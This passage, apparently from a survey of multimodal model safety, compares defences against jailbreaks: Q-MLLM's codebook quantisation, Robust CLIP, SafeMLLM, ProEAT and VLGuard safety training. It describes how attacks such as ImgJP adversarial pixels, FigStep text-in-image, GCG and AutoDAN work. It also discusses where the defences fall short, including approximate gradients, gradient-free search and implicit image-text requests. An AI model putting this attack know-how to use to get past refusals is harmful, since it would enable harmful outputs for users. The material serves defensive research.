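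$$\mathcal L_{\text{pretrain}}=\mathcal L_{\text{gen}}+0.5\,(\mathcal L_{\text{vq-patch}}+\mathcal L_{\text{vq-cls}})+0.1\,\|\tilde h_{\text{cls}}-H_{\text{caption}}\|_2^2$$

In the second stage, they froze the projector and the codebooks and instead trained the language model on LLaVA-1.5's conversation examples, using only the generative loss. The language model thus learns to answer from codes while the codebooks stay fixed.

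The two stages took 15.5 and 14.6 hours on a single H100 processor, compared with 14.8 and 14.5 hours for LLaVA-1.5. Neither stage includes adversarial images or training specifically aimed at safety. Any resistance Q-MLLM has to jailbreaks must therefore come from the quantisers and the language model's existing refusal training.

### Summary codes as a detector of harmful pictures

Training produces 128 summary codes but doesn't identify which ones represent harmful content. To label them, Zhao and colleagues ran a small calibration set through the trained model. It contained 50 pictures for each of seven harmful categories and 500 neutral ones, all from collections that they did not use for testing. For each code $k$, they calculated $P(c\mid k)$, the share of the pictures assigned to it that belonged to category $c$. They labelled each code with its most common harmful category if that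 category's share exceeded 0.6, and as neutral otherwise.

Suppose 20 calibration pictures map to code 17 and 14 of them show knives. The share is 70%, so code 17 becomes a knife code. If only 11 had shown knives, the share would have been 55% and the code would have stayed neutral.

When a user later sends a picture, the system looks up its summary code. If the code has a harmful label, the system refuses without running the language model or considering the user's question. A cook who asks how to sharpen the knife in a photograph gets the same refusal as someone who asks how to hurt a person with it.

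Zhao and colleagues tested the detector on the HOD and ToViLaG pictures described earlier, and compared it with several screening methods attached to LLaVA-1.5. LlavaGuard is a separate model trained to spot harmful pictures. SafeCLIP, by the same four researchers, uses CLIP's original CLS vector. ETA checks the picture and then the written answer. The table gives the defence success rates and, in the last row, the false-alarm rate on neutral pictures.

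| Pictures | No defence (LLaVA-1.5) | LlavaGuard | ETA | SafeCLIP | Q-MLLM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 3.2% | 84.0% | 83.6% | 87.2% | 92.3% |
| Blood | 0.4% | 34.0% | 54.8% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| Insulting gestures | 1.6% | 73.5% | 48.2% | 62.3% | 62.9% |
| Alcohol | 0.3% | 8.2% | 38.6% | 55.5% | 76.2% |
| Cigarettes | 0.5% | 50.3% | 54.5% | 64.5% | 70.9% |
| Guns | 0.7% | 62.7% | 51.2% | 65.5% | 81.0% |
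| Knives | 0.4% | 31.0% | 52.3% | 65.2% | 83.1% |
| Average DSR | 1.0% | 49.1% | 54.7% | 66.8% | 75.9% |
| FPR | 0% | 3.4% | 4.6% | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Q-MLLM had the best average, nine points above SafeCLIP at nearly the same false positive rate. Most of the lead came from alcohol, guns and knives. SafeCLIP did slightly better on blood, and LlavaGuard did clearly better on insulting gestures, for which its developers had specifically trained it.

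The rates measure only the detector. Only 55.6% of the bloody pictures matched a code labelled as blood, but the system also refused those that matched codes for knives, cigarettes and so on, which brings the DSR to 65.3%. The remaining 34.7% reached the language model, which refused essentially none of them. The other categories follow the same pattern.

The labels were stable. Most harmful categories concentrate on one or two codes, and for blood and insulting gestures a single code receives more than half of the pictures. Zhao and colleagues drew five calibration sets and tried thresholds of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average DSR stayed between 75.7% and 76.7%, and the FPR fell from 3.8% at the lowest threshold to 3.0% at the highest. A developer could therefore set up the detector with a few hundred pictures and little tuning.

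However, these results are probably weak evidence for discrete representations. Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement over SafeCLIP to the semantic loss, which brings the summary vector closer to the meaning of the caption. A developer could apply that loss to a continuous CLS vector and use an ordinary classifier. The results for the quantised InstructBLIP also suggest that the quality of the underlying vector matters most. Its encoder is less closely matched to text than CLIP, and its detector reached only 62.8%, with an FPR of 6.6%. The summary codebook groups pictures with little computation, but the argument about gradients and adversarial images depends on the patch codebook.

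### Results against jailbreaks

The jailbreak tests used four attacks from the previous section. Zhao and colleagues tested ImgJP with 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, under three limits on how much each pixel could change. They tested Qi and colleagues' attack with 40 requests and no pixel limit. The other two attacks were FigStep, which puts the request in the picture as text, and MM-SafetyBench, which illustrates the request. Among the defences compared, CAT fine-tunes the language model to resist attacks, and MLLM-Protector checks finished answers with a separate detector. All figures are defence success rates.

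| Attack | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 with CAT | LLaVA-1.5 with MLLM-Protector | LLaVA-1.5 with ETA | Q-MLLM-7B | Q-MLLM-8B | InstructBLIP | InstructBLIP with quantisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP, 8/255 | 58.5% | 99.0% | 97.1% | 96.1% | 100% | 100% | 60.2% | 100% |
| ImgJP, 16/255 | 54.4% | 84.0% | 95.3% | 95.6% | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 100% |
| ImgJP, no limit | 26.2% | 83.1% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 100% | 100% | 33.2% | 100% |
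| Qi and colleagues' attack | 50.0% | 95.0% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 55.0% | 97.5% |
| FigStep | 43.0% | 88.6% | 93.7% | 92.2% | 96.6% | 92.4% | 43.2% | 90.2% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 64.8% | 58.2% | 83.4% | 84.1% | 96.5% | 90.4% | 66.4% | 87.8% |
| Average | 49.5% | 84.7% | 91.7% | 92.1% | 98.4% | 96.9% | 51.9% | 95.9% |

The ImgJP rows are the main evidence for quantisation. When the attacker could change the pixels without limit, LLaVA-1.5 withstood about a quarter of the attempts, and Q-MLLM withstood all 520. Q-MLLM's defence success rate did not fall as the limit loosened, while the rates for the other defences in the table fell or at best held steady. CAT's fell most steeply, from 99.0% to 83.1%. If Q-MLLM's result holds against better attacks, it is more valuable than a high average, because the unlimited attack matters most for jailbreaks.

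The average counts ImgJP three times, once for each limit. If each of the four attacks is counted once, Q-MLLM-7B scores about 98% and ETA about 90%, so the weighting does not change the ranking. Some differences come from very few answers. On Qi and colleagues' attack, for example, the gap between 97.5% and ETA's 90.0% is three requests out of 40.

Comparing Q-MLLM with LLaVA-1.5 may exaggerate the effect of the quantisers, because the language models may differ. LLaVA-1.5 uses Vicuna. For Q-MLLM-7B, Zhao and colleagues name Llama 2 but cite the source for Vicuna, so it is unclear which they used. A chat version of Llama 2 would refuse more often even without quantisers. The two InstructBLIP columns are probably a fairer comparison, because they show the same architecture with and without quantisers. InstructBLIP's defence rate against unlimited ImgJP rose from 33.2% to 100% with quantisers,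 so a difference between language models is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

Zhao and colleagues also gave Q-MLLM-7B the 40 requests from Qi and colleagues' attack as text alone, and it refused 97.5% of them. It refused the same share when the optimised adversarial image was added. On this set the image gave the attacker no advantage, as one would expect if the quantiser destroyed the attack.

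FigStep and MM-SafetyBench use no optimised pixels, so the gradient argument does not apply to them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that quantisation blurs the harmful content. Q-MLLM-7B refused all of these requests when they came as text alone, but only 96.6% and 96.5% of them when they came with the pictures. Zhao and colleagues therefore concede that some harmful influence still gets through the codebook.

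Q-MLLM adds little delay. Over 500 pairs of pictures and questions, the average time per answer rose from 1.13 to 1.18 seconds at 16-bit precision and from 1.35 to 1.43 seconds at 32-bit, or about 5%. Defences that check the answer often need more computation. Zhao and colleagues report that one of them, ECSO, uses four times the normal computation for a single harmful picture. Q-MLLM's loss of ability on ordinary visual tasks is harder to assess than its speed.

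### Why the attack stalled

To find out why ImgJP failed, Zhao and colleagues ran it for 2,000 iterations on a single harmful request with no pixel limit. They tracked the attack's loss, which falls as the model becomes more likely to give the answer the attacker wants. The step size is how much an iteration can change each pixel value, and a step of 1/255 changes it by one level.

Against LLaVA-1.5 the loss fell steadily and dropped below 50 after 500 iterations. Against Q-MLLM, the result depended on the step size:

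| Step size | Progress of the attack on Q-MLLM |
|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | The loss barely changed and settled at a much higher value than with larger steps |
| 1/255 | The loss fell for about 250 iterations and then stopped falling |
| 4/255 | The loss moved in larger jumps and settled after about 500 iterations |

They explain these curves in terms of cells and boundaries. Small steps almost never push a patch vector into another cell, so the attack makes almost no progress. Larger steps sometimes cross a boundary, so the attack advances in jumps, but much less than it does against LLaVA-1.5, where the descent is smooth. They add that the stop-gradient operation blocks the path from the output back to the pixels, and that quantisation error acts as noise that disrupts a finely tuned attack.

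This account fits the order of the three curves, but it does not explain why the loss fell for 250 iterations in a row, which should not have happened if no gradient information reached the pixels. Some evidently did, perhaps because the attack used the same kind of approximate gradient as the training. In that case, the flat part of the curve shows that one search got stuck, and an attacker with a better approximation or more restarts might reduce the loss further.

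The explanation for the smallest step is also incomplete, because changes to the pixels accumulate over iterations. Two thousand steps of half a level could move a pixel value by 1,000 levels, nearly four times its range, if they all pointed the same way. A small step alone therefore cannot keep the attack inside a cell. The steps must also have cancelled out or had no useful direction, which again suggests that the quality of the gradient mattered more than the width of the cells.

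Quantisation error is deterministic, unlike ordinary noise. The same picture always produces the same codes, so an attacker can measure the effect of each change exactly and as often as they like.

Counting how many of the 576 patch codes an attack on a picture changes would help to separate these explanations, but Zhao and colleagues do not report this number. If hardly any codes change, the quantiser is absorbing the attack. If most change and the model still refuses, the attacker can reach other codes but doesn't know which ones he needs.

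### The one failure and the stated limits

Q-MLLM-7B complied with one of the 40 requests in Qi and colleagues' attack, a request for a tweet defending a racist claim about crime. It also complied when the request came without a picture, which supports Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the fault lay in the language model's refusal training and not in the quantiser. They then used LED, a method from their own earlier work that edits a model's weights, to make the model refuse this request, and the DSR rose to 100%. This score adds little evidence, since they repaired the one known failure and then repeated the same test.

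Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a family of computer vision attacks, such as Square Attack, that change an image at random and keep the changes that help, without computing a gradient. They offer no guarantee against these attacks, but argue that jailbreaks should be hard to find this way because the objective is complex, the model is large and the attacker has only 16,000 patch codes to work with.

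The last of these reasons is weaker than it sounds, because there are $10^{2421}$ ways to arrange those codes. A better argument for the defence is that the attacker cannot choose the codes directly, but has to find pixels that the encoder and projector will turn into the desired codes. Some grids of codes may not correspond to any image.

Another limit is token collisions, in which unrelated inputs receive the same code. In the toy codebook, (0.30, 0.10) and (−0.40, 0.20) both become (0, 0), so the rest of the model processes them identically. The loss of detail that removes an attack can also remove information the user wanted.

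### Earlier work on defensive quantisation

The idea that rounding might erase an attack predates multimodal chat models. Zhao and colleagues drew on *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019), which studied a simpler operation on image classifiers, rounding the numbers inside the network to a few bits. Engineers often do this to reduce computation. Since adversarial changes are small, one would expect the rounding to remove them.

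Lin and colleagues, by contrast, found that rounding made their classifier more vulnerable to a gradient attack. Its accuracy under attack fell from 39.3% at full precision to 30.2% with 5-bit rounding and 14.1% with 3-bit rounding. On ordinary test pictures, 5-bit rounding barely changed its accuracy, from 94.8% to 94.7%.

Lin and colleagues explain this by noting that each layer of a network can enlarge the difference between a clean picture and an attacked one before rounding. Once the difference is large enough, rounding increases it further, as in the toy codebook, where a move of 0.10 becomes a jump of 1. When they tested 3-bit rounding after the first layer, it shrank the difference for small pixel changes and enlarged it for changes above 3/255.

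To fix this, they added a penalty during training that controls each layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. With the strongest penalty, the 5-bit network's accuracy under attack rose from 30.2% to 51.8%. But the full-precision network with the same penalty reached 49.1%, so most of the improvement came from preventing amplification, and quantisation added only 2.7 points.

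This evidence gives Q-MLLM only qualified support. Its quantisers come after CLIP's encoder, where a small change to the pixels may already have grown, and its training includes no penalty to limit that growth. Vector quantisation differs from rounding single numbers because the codes are learned and a cell can be much wider than a rounding interval. The 2019 experiments do not show that Q-MLLM fails to absorb perturbations, but they are a reason not to assume that it absorbs them.

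### Other defences that use a codebook

Other researchers have placed codebooks at different stages of processing. *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization* (2023) quantises the picture itself, before any network can amplify a change. The method cuts the picture into patches, groups similar patches to build a codebook for that picture, and replaces each patch with an entry from the codebook. In *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* (2021), Mao, Jiang and colleagues kept the continuous image input and added discrete tokens to it. Their classifiers improved by up to 12% across seven robustness benchmarks, and they argue that the tokens encourage a model to rely on overall shape instead of local texture. The benefit they describe cannot come from blocking gradients, because gradients can still pass through the continuous input.

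*PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) uses the idea against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants altered pictures in a model's training data. It compresses each picture to codes from a codebook of 512 and rebuilds the picture from them. The argument, similar to Zhao and colleagues', is that someone who alters the pixels cannot precisely control which codes come out. A codebook of 512 discards more detail than one of 16,000, including more of whatever the attacker has added.

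A more theoretical case comes from Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026), in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*. They protect a network that identifies the type of a radio signal, and they justify the codebook by the information bottleneck principle. A good internal representation $Z$ should tell as much as possible about the correct label $Y$ and as little as possible about the rest of the input $X$:

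$$\max\ \ I(Z;Y)-\beta\, I(Z;X)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly to compress. An adversarial perturbation is a part of $X$ unrelated to the true label, so a representation with limited capacity should drop it. On this view, discarding information provides the protection, which could survive even if the attacker had a perfect gradient.

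Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic tried two designs. In one, the codebook is in a separate network that compresses and rebuilds the signal before it reaches the classifier. In the other, the codebook is inside the classifier. They report that both designs made classification more robust, and that the separate network worked better with discrete codes than with continuous ones. However, they calculated the attack on the separate-network design from the classifier's weights alone, so it did not account for the codebook.

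The principle is harder to apply to a chat model. A radio classifier needs to preserve only enough information to tell six signal types apart, but Q-MLLM must preserve whatever a user might ask about, from the text on a label to the number of people in a room, so it cannot compress images nearly as much.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked models that use ordinary discrete tokenizers, which were not designed as a defence. They tested FuseLIP, which reads images through a tokenizer called TiTok, on classification and image-text retrieval. The attacker could change each pixel value by 2/255 and used a substitute gradient to get past the quantisation step. Average accuracy fell from 77.3% to 4.0%. With a different tokenizer, UniTok, average classification accuracy fell from 84.1% to zero. These attacks were meant to cause wrong answers, not jailbreaks, so the figures do not transfer directly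 to Q-MLLM. But they show that a discrete image representation does not by itself make a model robust.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues then retrained the tokenizers' encoders, leaving the codebooks unchanged, so that an attacked picture would produce nearly the same vectors as the clean one. With one version of the retrained UniTok, average accuracy was 65.1% under the same 2/255 attack and 50.1% at 4/255, while accuracy on clean pictures fell to 77.8%. The codebook can help with this kind of training because a vector that stays inside its cell still produces the right code, so the encoder does not have to cancel the attack completely.

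## Training the model to withstand attacks

A quantiser works only on the image, so it cannot stop a typed suffix or a nested fiction, and it does not fix any gaps in the model's refusal training. A developer can instead keep the continuous image vectors and change the model's weights through further training. If the training succeeds, the model refuses harmful requests whether an attacker has tampered with the image, the text or both. The finished model needs no extra component and runs as fast as before. An attacker who downloads an open model can delete its filter, but a defence trained into the weights is still there when they compute gradients to design an attack.

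Developers can train a model to withstand attacks in two ways. In adversarial training, they generate attacks while the model trains and teach it to behave properly under them. In safety training, they add harmful pictures, without optimised pixels, to the examples from which the model learns to refuse.

### The adversarial training objective

Most adversarial training follows a formula that Madry and colleagues applied to image classifiers in 2018. For an image $X$, a text $t$ and the answer $y$ that the developer wants, it is

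$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{(X,t,y)}\left[\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log p_\theta(y\mid X+\delta,\,t)\ \right]$$

The inner maximum is an attack, which holds the weights $\theta$ fixed and searches for the change $\delta$, within the budget ε, that makes the desired answer least probable. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to make the desired answer probable again on the attacked image, averaged over the training examples ($\mathbb E$). The two parts alternate, so each new attack targets the current model.

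If $y$ is a correct caption, the model learns to describe attacked pictures correctly, and if $y$ is a refusal, it learns to refuse under attack. A model can be good at one of these skills and bad at the other.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with a few steps of the gradient procedure that attackers use. Each step takes about as much computation as a normal training step. Because the search is short, the model learns to resist only the attacks that such a search can find, and a longer or better one may still succeed.

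### Robust CLIP: training only the vision encoder

The cheapest place to apply this idea is the vision encoder, which is much smaller than the language model. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, trained CLIP's encoder to give nearly the same output for an attacked picture as the original encoder gives for the clean one. With $\phi$ for the new encoder, $\phi_0$ for the original and $Z$ for the attacked picture, their objective is

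$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|Z-X_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|\phi(Z)-\phi_0(X_i)\|_2^2$$

The formula needs no captions or labels, because the original encoder supplies the target. The permitted values of $Z$ include the clean picture, so a small loss also keeps the new encoder's output for clean pictures close to the original encoder's. A developer can then put the new encoder into an existing LLaVA without retraining the projector or the language model. The training took two passes through ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

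The main tests measured how well LLaVA-1.5 could still describe pictures under attack, using CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption matches captions written by people. With the original encoder, an attack with a budget of 4/255 reduced the score from 115.5 to 3.1. With the version of the new encoder trained at the same budget, the score was 102.4 on clean pictures and 40.9 under attack. The new encoder also reduced accuracy on questions about text in clean pictures from 37.1% to 27.6%.

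Schlarmann and colleagues then ran Qi and colleagues' jailbreak attack separately against LLaVA with each encoder. The table shows how many of the 40 harmful requests succeeded.

| Pixel limit | Original CLIP | Robust CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 |

Adversarial images with pixel changes of up to 32/255, eight times the limit used in training, gave the attacker almost nothing beyond what the model would have answered anyway. At 64/255, the images helped the attacker again. The table doesn't include an attack without a pixel limit. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness.

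Another limit of this approach is that a stable encoder does not make the language model more willing to refuse. In the first row of the table, 13 of the 40 requests succeeded without an attack. The encoder also offers no obvious protection when the picture contains a written request, because it would pass the request on accurately. *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on LLaVA-1.5. Robust CLIP reduced FigStep's success rate only from 36% to 34%, and that of requests illustrated in the picture from 32% to 25%. On another model, mPLUG-Owl2, the same kind of encoder training reduced FigStep's rate from 32% to 4%. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions also fell, from 65.0% to 58.4%, so it may simply have become worse at reading the pictures.

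### Starting from a stronger encoder

Robust CLIP has to stay close to the original CLIP so that existing models can use it. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that this requirement limits how robust it can become. They trained a new LLaVA-1.5 with a different encoder of the same size as Robust CLIP. Other researchers had trained that encoder on attacked images from the start, using image-text pairs from the web. In a second version, Malik, Naseer and Khan also applied the min-max objective to the projector and the language model during instruction tuning.

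The tests used 500 pictures from each of six collections, two for captioning and four for question answering. The attacks had a budget of 8/255, twice the training budget. If the first attempt failed on a picture, the search was repeated with higher numerical precision.

| Model | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
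| The same, with adversarial training of the projector and language model | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5% | 0% |
| LLaVA with Robust CLIP | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| LLaVA with the stronger encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial training of the projector and language model | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the encoder. Adversarial training of the rest of the model added about two points on captions and four on questions. When Malik and colleagues also trained the encoder in this second stage, the caption score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1, apparently because the new training damaged what the encoder had already learned.

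Surprisingly, adversarial training on top of the original CLIP (second row) made the model worse on clean pictures and gave it no robustness. Malik and colleagues conclude that a robust encoder is a strict prerequisite for training the rest of the model. An attack on the original encoder probably leaves so little of the picture in the image vectors that no amount of training lets the language model recover the right caption. The language model may then learn to rely less on the picture, which would explain the worse results on clean pictures.

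Although these models had no training against jailbreaks, Malik and colleagues report that they also wrote much less toxic text in response to adversarial images at every attack strength tested. This agrees with the Robust CLIP table. A robust encoder removes much of the effect of optimised pixels, and leaves the language model with whatever tendency to refuse it already had.

### SafeMLLM: attacks among the word vectors

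*Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced SafeMLLM, a method that trains models for refusal instead of accurate description. The paper appeared first as a preprint and then at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. The figures here are from the preprint.

To train against both image and text attacks, Yin and colleagues insert eight free vectors before the harmful request, where the image would be, and eight after it, where a suffix would be. The vectors need not match any word or image, so the method can optimise them directly using gradients. This avoids optimising an adversarial image and a text suffix in every round, which is slow because the image has to pass through the encoder and fills hundreds of positions in the language model's input, while the suffix requires a search through the vocabulary.

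Write $q$ for a harmful request, $c$ for the opening of a compliant answer and $r$ for a refusal. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote both kinds of answer in varied wording. $P$ stands for the sixteen inserted vectors. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The program draws four harmful requests and starts the inserted vectors from ordinary word vectors.
2. In the attack step, it keeps the model fixed and adjusts $P$ over 40 gradient steps to make the compliant openings likely and the refusals unlikely.
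3. In the defence step, it keeps $P$ fixed and updates the model so that refusals become likely again in spite of the inserted vectors.
4. In the same update, it trains the model to answer four harmless questions about pictures correctly.

The attack step minimises this loss, summed over the requests:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}=-\log p(c\mid P,q)\;-\;0.1\,\log\frac{p(c\mid P,q)}{p(c\mid P,q)+p(r\mid P,q)}$$

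The first term rewards a high probability of the compliant opening. The fraction in the second, contrastive term is the compliant opening's share of the two probabilities. If the opening is four times as likely as the refusal, the share is 80%. This term lowers the refusal's probability relative to the opening's. Yin and colleagues explain that only lowering the refusal's probability could make the model produce nonsense. The defence step uses the same loss with $c$ and $r$ exchanged, plus a utility loss for the harmless questions.

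Training changes the projector and the language model through LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model instead of changing all its weights. The vision encoder does not change. The complete run used 100 harmful requests and 500 harmless image-question pairs, and took 250 rounds, or about four hours on one A100 GPU.

Zhao and colleagues say an advantage of quantisation is that it avoids compute-intensive safety training. Whether SafeMLLM takes more compute than quantisation depends on whether the developer already has a model. Q-MLLM's quantisers add very little training time when a developer builds an adapter model from scratch. Adding them to an existing model would mean repeating nearly all of its training, and SafeMLLM would then take much less compute.

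### What SafeMLLM achieved

Yin and colleagues tested MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, each in a smaller and a larger version. The attacker had the weights of the defended model and could change the pixels without limit. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the two LLaVA models, for which all the comparisons are available. R2D2 and CAT adversarially train the language model alone, before it is connected to an image encoder. AutoDAN is a text attack that rewrites a prompt template in fluent language instead of adding gibberish.

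| Attack | No defence | VLGuard | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP | 67.0% | 62.0% | 44.0% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| Qi and colleagues' attack | 48.8% | 8.8% | 17.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| GCG | 63.0% | 52.5% | 39.0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 82.5% | 71.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 0.5% |
| FigStep | 43.0% | 1.0% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 25.3% | 0% | 21.3% | 8.3% | 0% |

Across all six models, SafeMLLM reduced the success rate of ImgJP from 64.0% to 1.5% and that of AutoDAN from 81.2% to 0.2%. The highest rate for any single model with SafeMLLM was 6%, for ImgJP against the smaller LLaVA.

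SafeMLLM was trained without adversarial images, yet it stopped nearly all attacks that used them. To test whether training on such images would help, Yin and colleagues replaced the eight vectors in front of the request with an optimised image. This lowered ImgJP's success rate from 6% to 5% on the smaller LLaVA model and left it at 0% on the larger one. Each round of training took four times as long on the smaller model and almost seven times as long on the larger one. CAT's results also suggest that the language model can learn to resist adversarial images without training on any. On LLaVA, CAT was nearly as effective as SafeMLLM against ImgJP, but it did much worse on the other models, where up to half of the attacks succeeded.

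A robust encoder may be necessary for accurate descriptions under attack but not for refusals. This would explain why SafeMLLM succeeds even though Malik and colleagues found that training on top of an ordinary encoder fails. A model can refuse an openly typed request using only the text, which an attack like ImgJP leaves intact, but captioning an attacked picture requires information that the attack may have destroyed.

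Yin and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and attacked the larger models with ImgJP. Removing the vectors in front of the request raised the success rate from 0% to 23% on InstructBLIP and to 5% on MiniGPT-4. Removing the contrastive terms raised it to 18% on InstructBLIP and 23% on MiniGPT-4. On LLaVA it never exceeded 1%, perhaps because LLaVA's language model already had more safety training. They did not try training with the same refusals but without any inserted vectors, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the attacks used in training from that of the refusals. The comparison with VLGuard, which trains on refusals alone, suggests that the attacks used in training help a great deal against ImgJP, GCG and AutoDAN, but hardly at all against FigStep and MM-SafetyBench.

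The ImgJP row warrants some caution because the search for each image ran for 100 iterations, and a short search is most likely to stop too early on a defended model. That number is standard for ImgJP, but when Schlarmann and colleagues tried to force LLaVA to output an exact sentence, they used 10,000 iterations and found that 500 gave a much weaker attack. The numbers are not directly comparable, since their attack had a harder goal and a tight limit on pixel changes.

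### Attacks outside the training data

SafeMLLM's results on FigStep suggest that adversarial training can protect against some attacks that are not in the training data, contrary to the usual objection, because the model never trained on writing in pictures. However, the results may partly reflect damage to the model's ability to read. On MM-Vet, a 217-question test of general ability, SafeMLLM reduced the smaller InstructBLIP's score for reading text from 22.6 to 13.5. LLaVA's reading scores did not fall, and FigStep still failed every time, so lost reading ability cannot be the main explanation for LLaVA.

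Lu and colleagues provide a second test. Their method, ProEAT, trains the projector and language model to refuse when the input contains both a real adversarial image, with a budget of 8/255, and a suffix from GCG. They then tested it on attacks from JailBreakV-28K, a public collection of ready-made jailbreaks. The success rates on LLaVA-1.5 were:

| Attack | No defence | VLGuard | ProEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
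| Text that disguises the request as a logical task | 64% | 5% | 0% |
| Text that uses persuasion | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Text built on a jailbreak template | 69% | 50% | 8% |
| FigStep | 36% | 0% | 18% |
| Request illustrated in the picture | 32% | 0% | 0% |

ProEAT's training carried over well to disguised text but only partly to text in images. Its training images are photographs with altered pixels, so the model had little chance to learn that a harmful request can come from an image. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose slightly, from 54.5% to 57.7%.

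Lu and colleagues trained against optimised pixels but assumed an attacker without access to the weights, and none of the five attacks in the table optimises an image on the defended model. The results therefore show how well adversarial training carries over to other attacks, but don't measure how well it works against the kind it was built for.

Attacks are harder to stop when neither the picture nor the text is harmful on its own. For example, a user might send a photograph of a front door with a neighbour's name on it and ask how to open this type of lock without a key. Someone locked out of their own home could ask the same question, and the photograph shows only a door. Zhang, Li and Lu, in *CrossGuard*, call such attacks implicit and explain that researchers have neglected them largely because good examples are scarce. Their system, ImpForge, uses reinforcement learning to generate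 examples in 14 domains. SafeMLLM and ProEAT both train on requests that are harmful as typed, so their low attack success rates are weak evidence that they resist implicit attacks.

### Teaching refusals with harmful pictures

Safety training starts from a simpler diagnosis. If models learned to refuse from text alone, developers should show them harmful pictures too. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) introduced VLGuard, a training set of 2,000 images for this purpose. It contains both safe and unsafe examples, and the unsafe ones come with the safe answer that the model should give. The fine-tuning is ordinary supervised learning, with no inner attack:

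$$\min_\theta\ -\sum_i \log p_\theta(r_i\mid X_i,t_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the safe answer to picture $X_i$ and text $t_i$. A developer can mix these examples into the original instruction tuning or train on them afterwards, either updating all the weights or using LoRA.

Training greatly improves resistance to attacks that need no gradient. In Yin and colleagues' tests, VLGuard reduced FigStep's success rate on LLaVA from 43% to 1% and that of MM-SafetyBench from 25% to 0%. Lu and colleagues also measured 0% on both types of attack. These attacks do not tamper with pixels, so it is unsurprising that the right kind of training examples can stop most of them. The results are also good evidence that the original weakness came partly from a gap in the training data.

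VLGuard training was less effective against optimised pixels. ImgJP's average success rate across the two LLaVA models fell only from 67% to 62%. It dropped from 59% to 36% on the larger model but rose from 75% to 88% on the smaller one. GCG's suffixes showed the same pattern. Training on refusals evidently made refusals more likely on ordinary inputs without making it any harder to reduce that likelihood through gradient-based optimisation.

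Yin and colleagues' conclusion that VLGuard cannot withstand white-box attacks is a little too strong. In their own table, VLGuard reduced the success rate of Qi and colleagues' attack from 49% to 9%. That attack does not aim to make the model comply with a request, so it may work less well on a model that has learned to refuse more firmly. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* claims to provide only an initial layer of safety and acknowledges that more sophisticated attacks could still succeed.

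### Carrying text refusals over to images

Collecting refusals for every kind of harmful picture takes work, and the language model can already refuse similar requests in text. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) examines why this ability does not extend to pictures. According to the paper, refusals depend on the hidden states in certain layers, which are the vectors the model computes there for each position. In those layers, the hidden states for a picture differ too much from those for a text with the same meaning, so the picture does not trigger a refusal.

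Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this, because it measures only whether the model's written answer fits the picture. A model can learn to name a gun in a photograph without representing the photograph internally in the way it represents the word. The proposed remedy, Text-Guided Alignment (TGA), retrieves a related text for each training picture and trains the model to bring the picture's hidden states closer to those of the text. Q-MLLM's semantic loss uses a similar idea, but applies it only to the summary code.

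This explanation fits Gong and colleagues' finding that harmful and harmless questions became hard to tell apart in the last layers of two models when the questions were presented as images. If the alignment worked perfectly, the model would be no more likely to refuse a photograph of a kitchen knife than the words "a kitchen knife".

Alignment on ordinary pictures is unlikely to stop an attacker who optimises pixels. The training brings the hidden states of normal photographs close to those of related texts, but it does not constrain the hidden states of a picture that someone has altered to move them elsewhere. To defend against such pictures, the developer would have to include them in the training, which would make it adversarial training.

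### Preferences and reasoning

Preference training gives the model two answers to the same input and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. With images, the input can be a harmful picture and question, with a refusal as the better answer and a compliant reply as the worse one. Researchers have also trained multimodal models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of the model's answers. The main objection to this method, raised in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, is that it needs a great deal of human annotation and is difficult to train.

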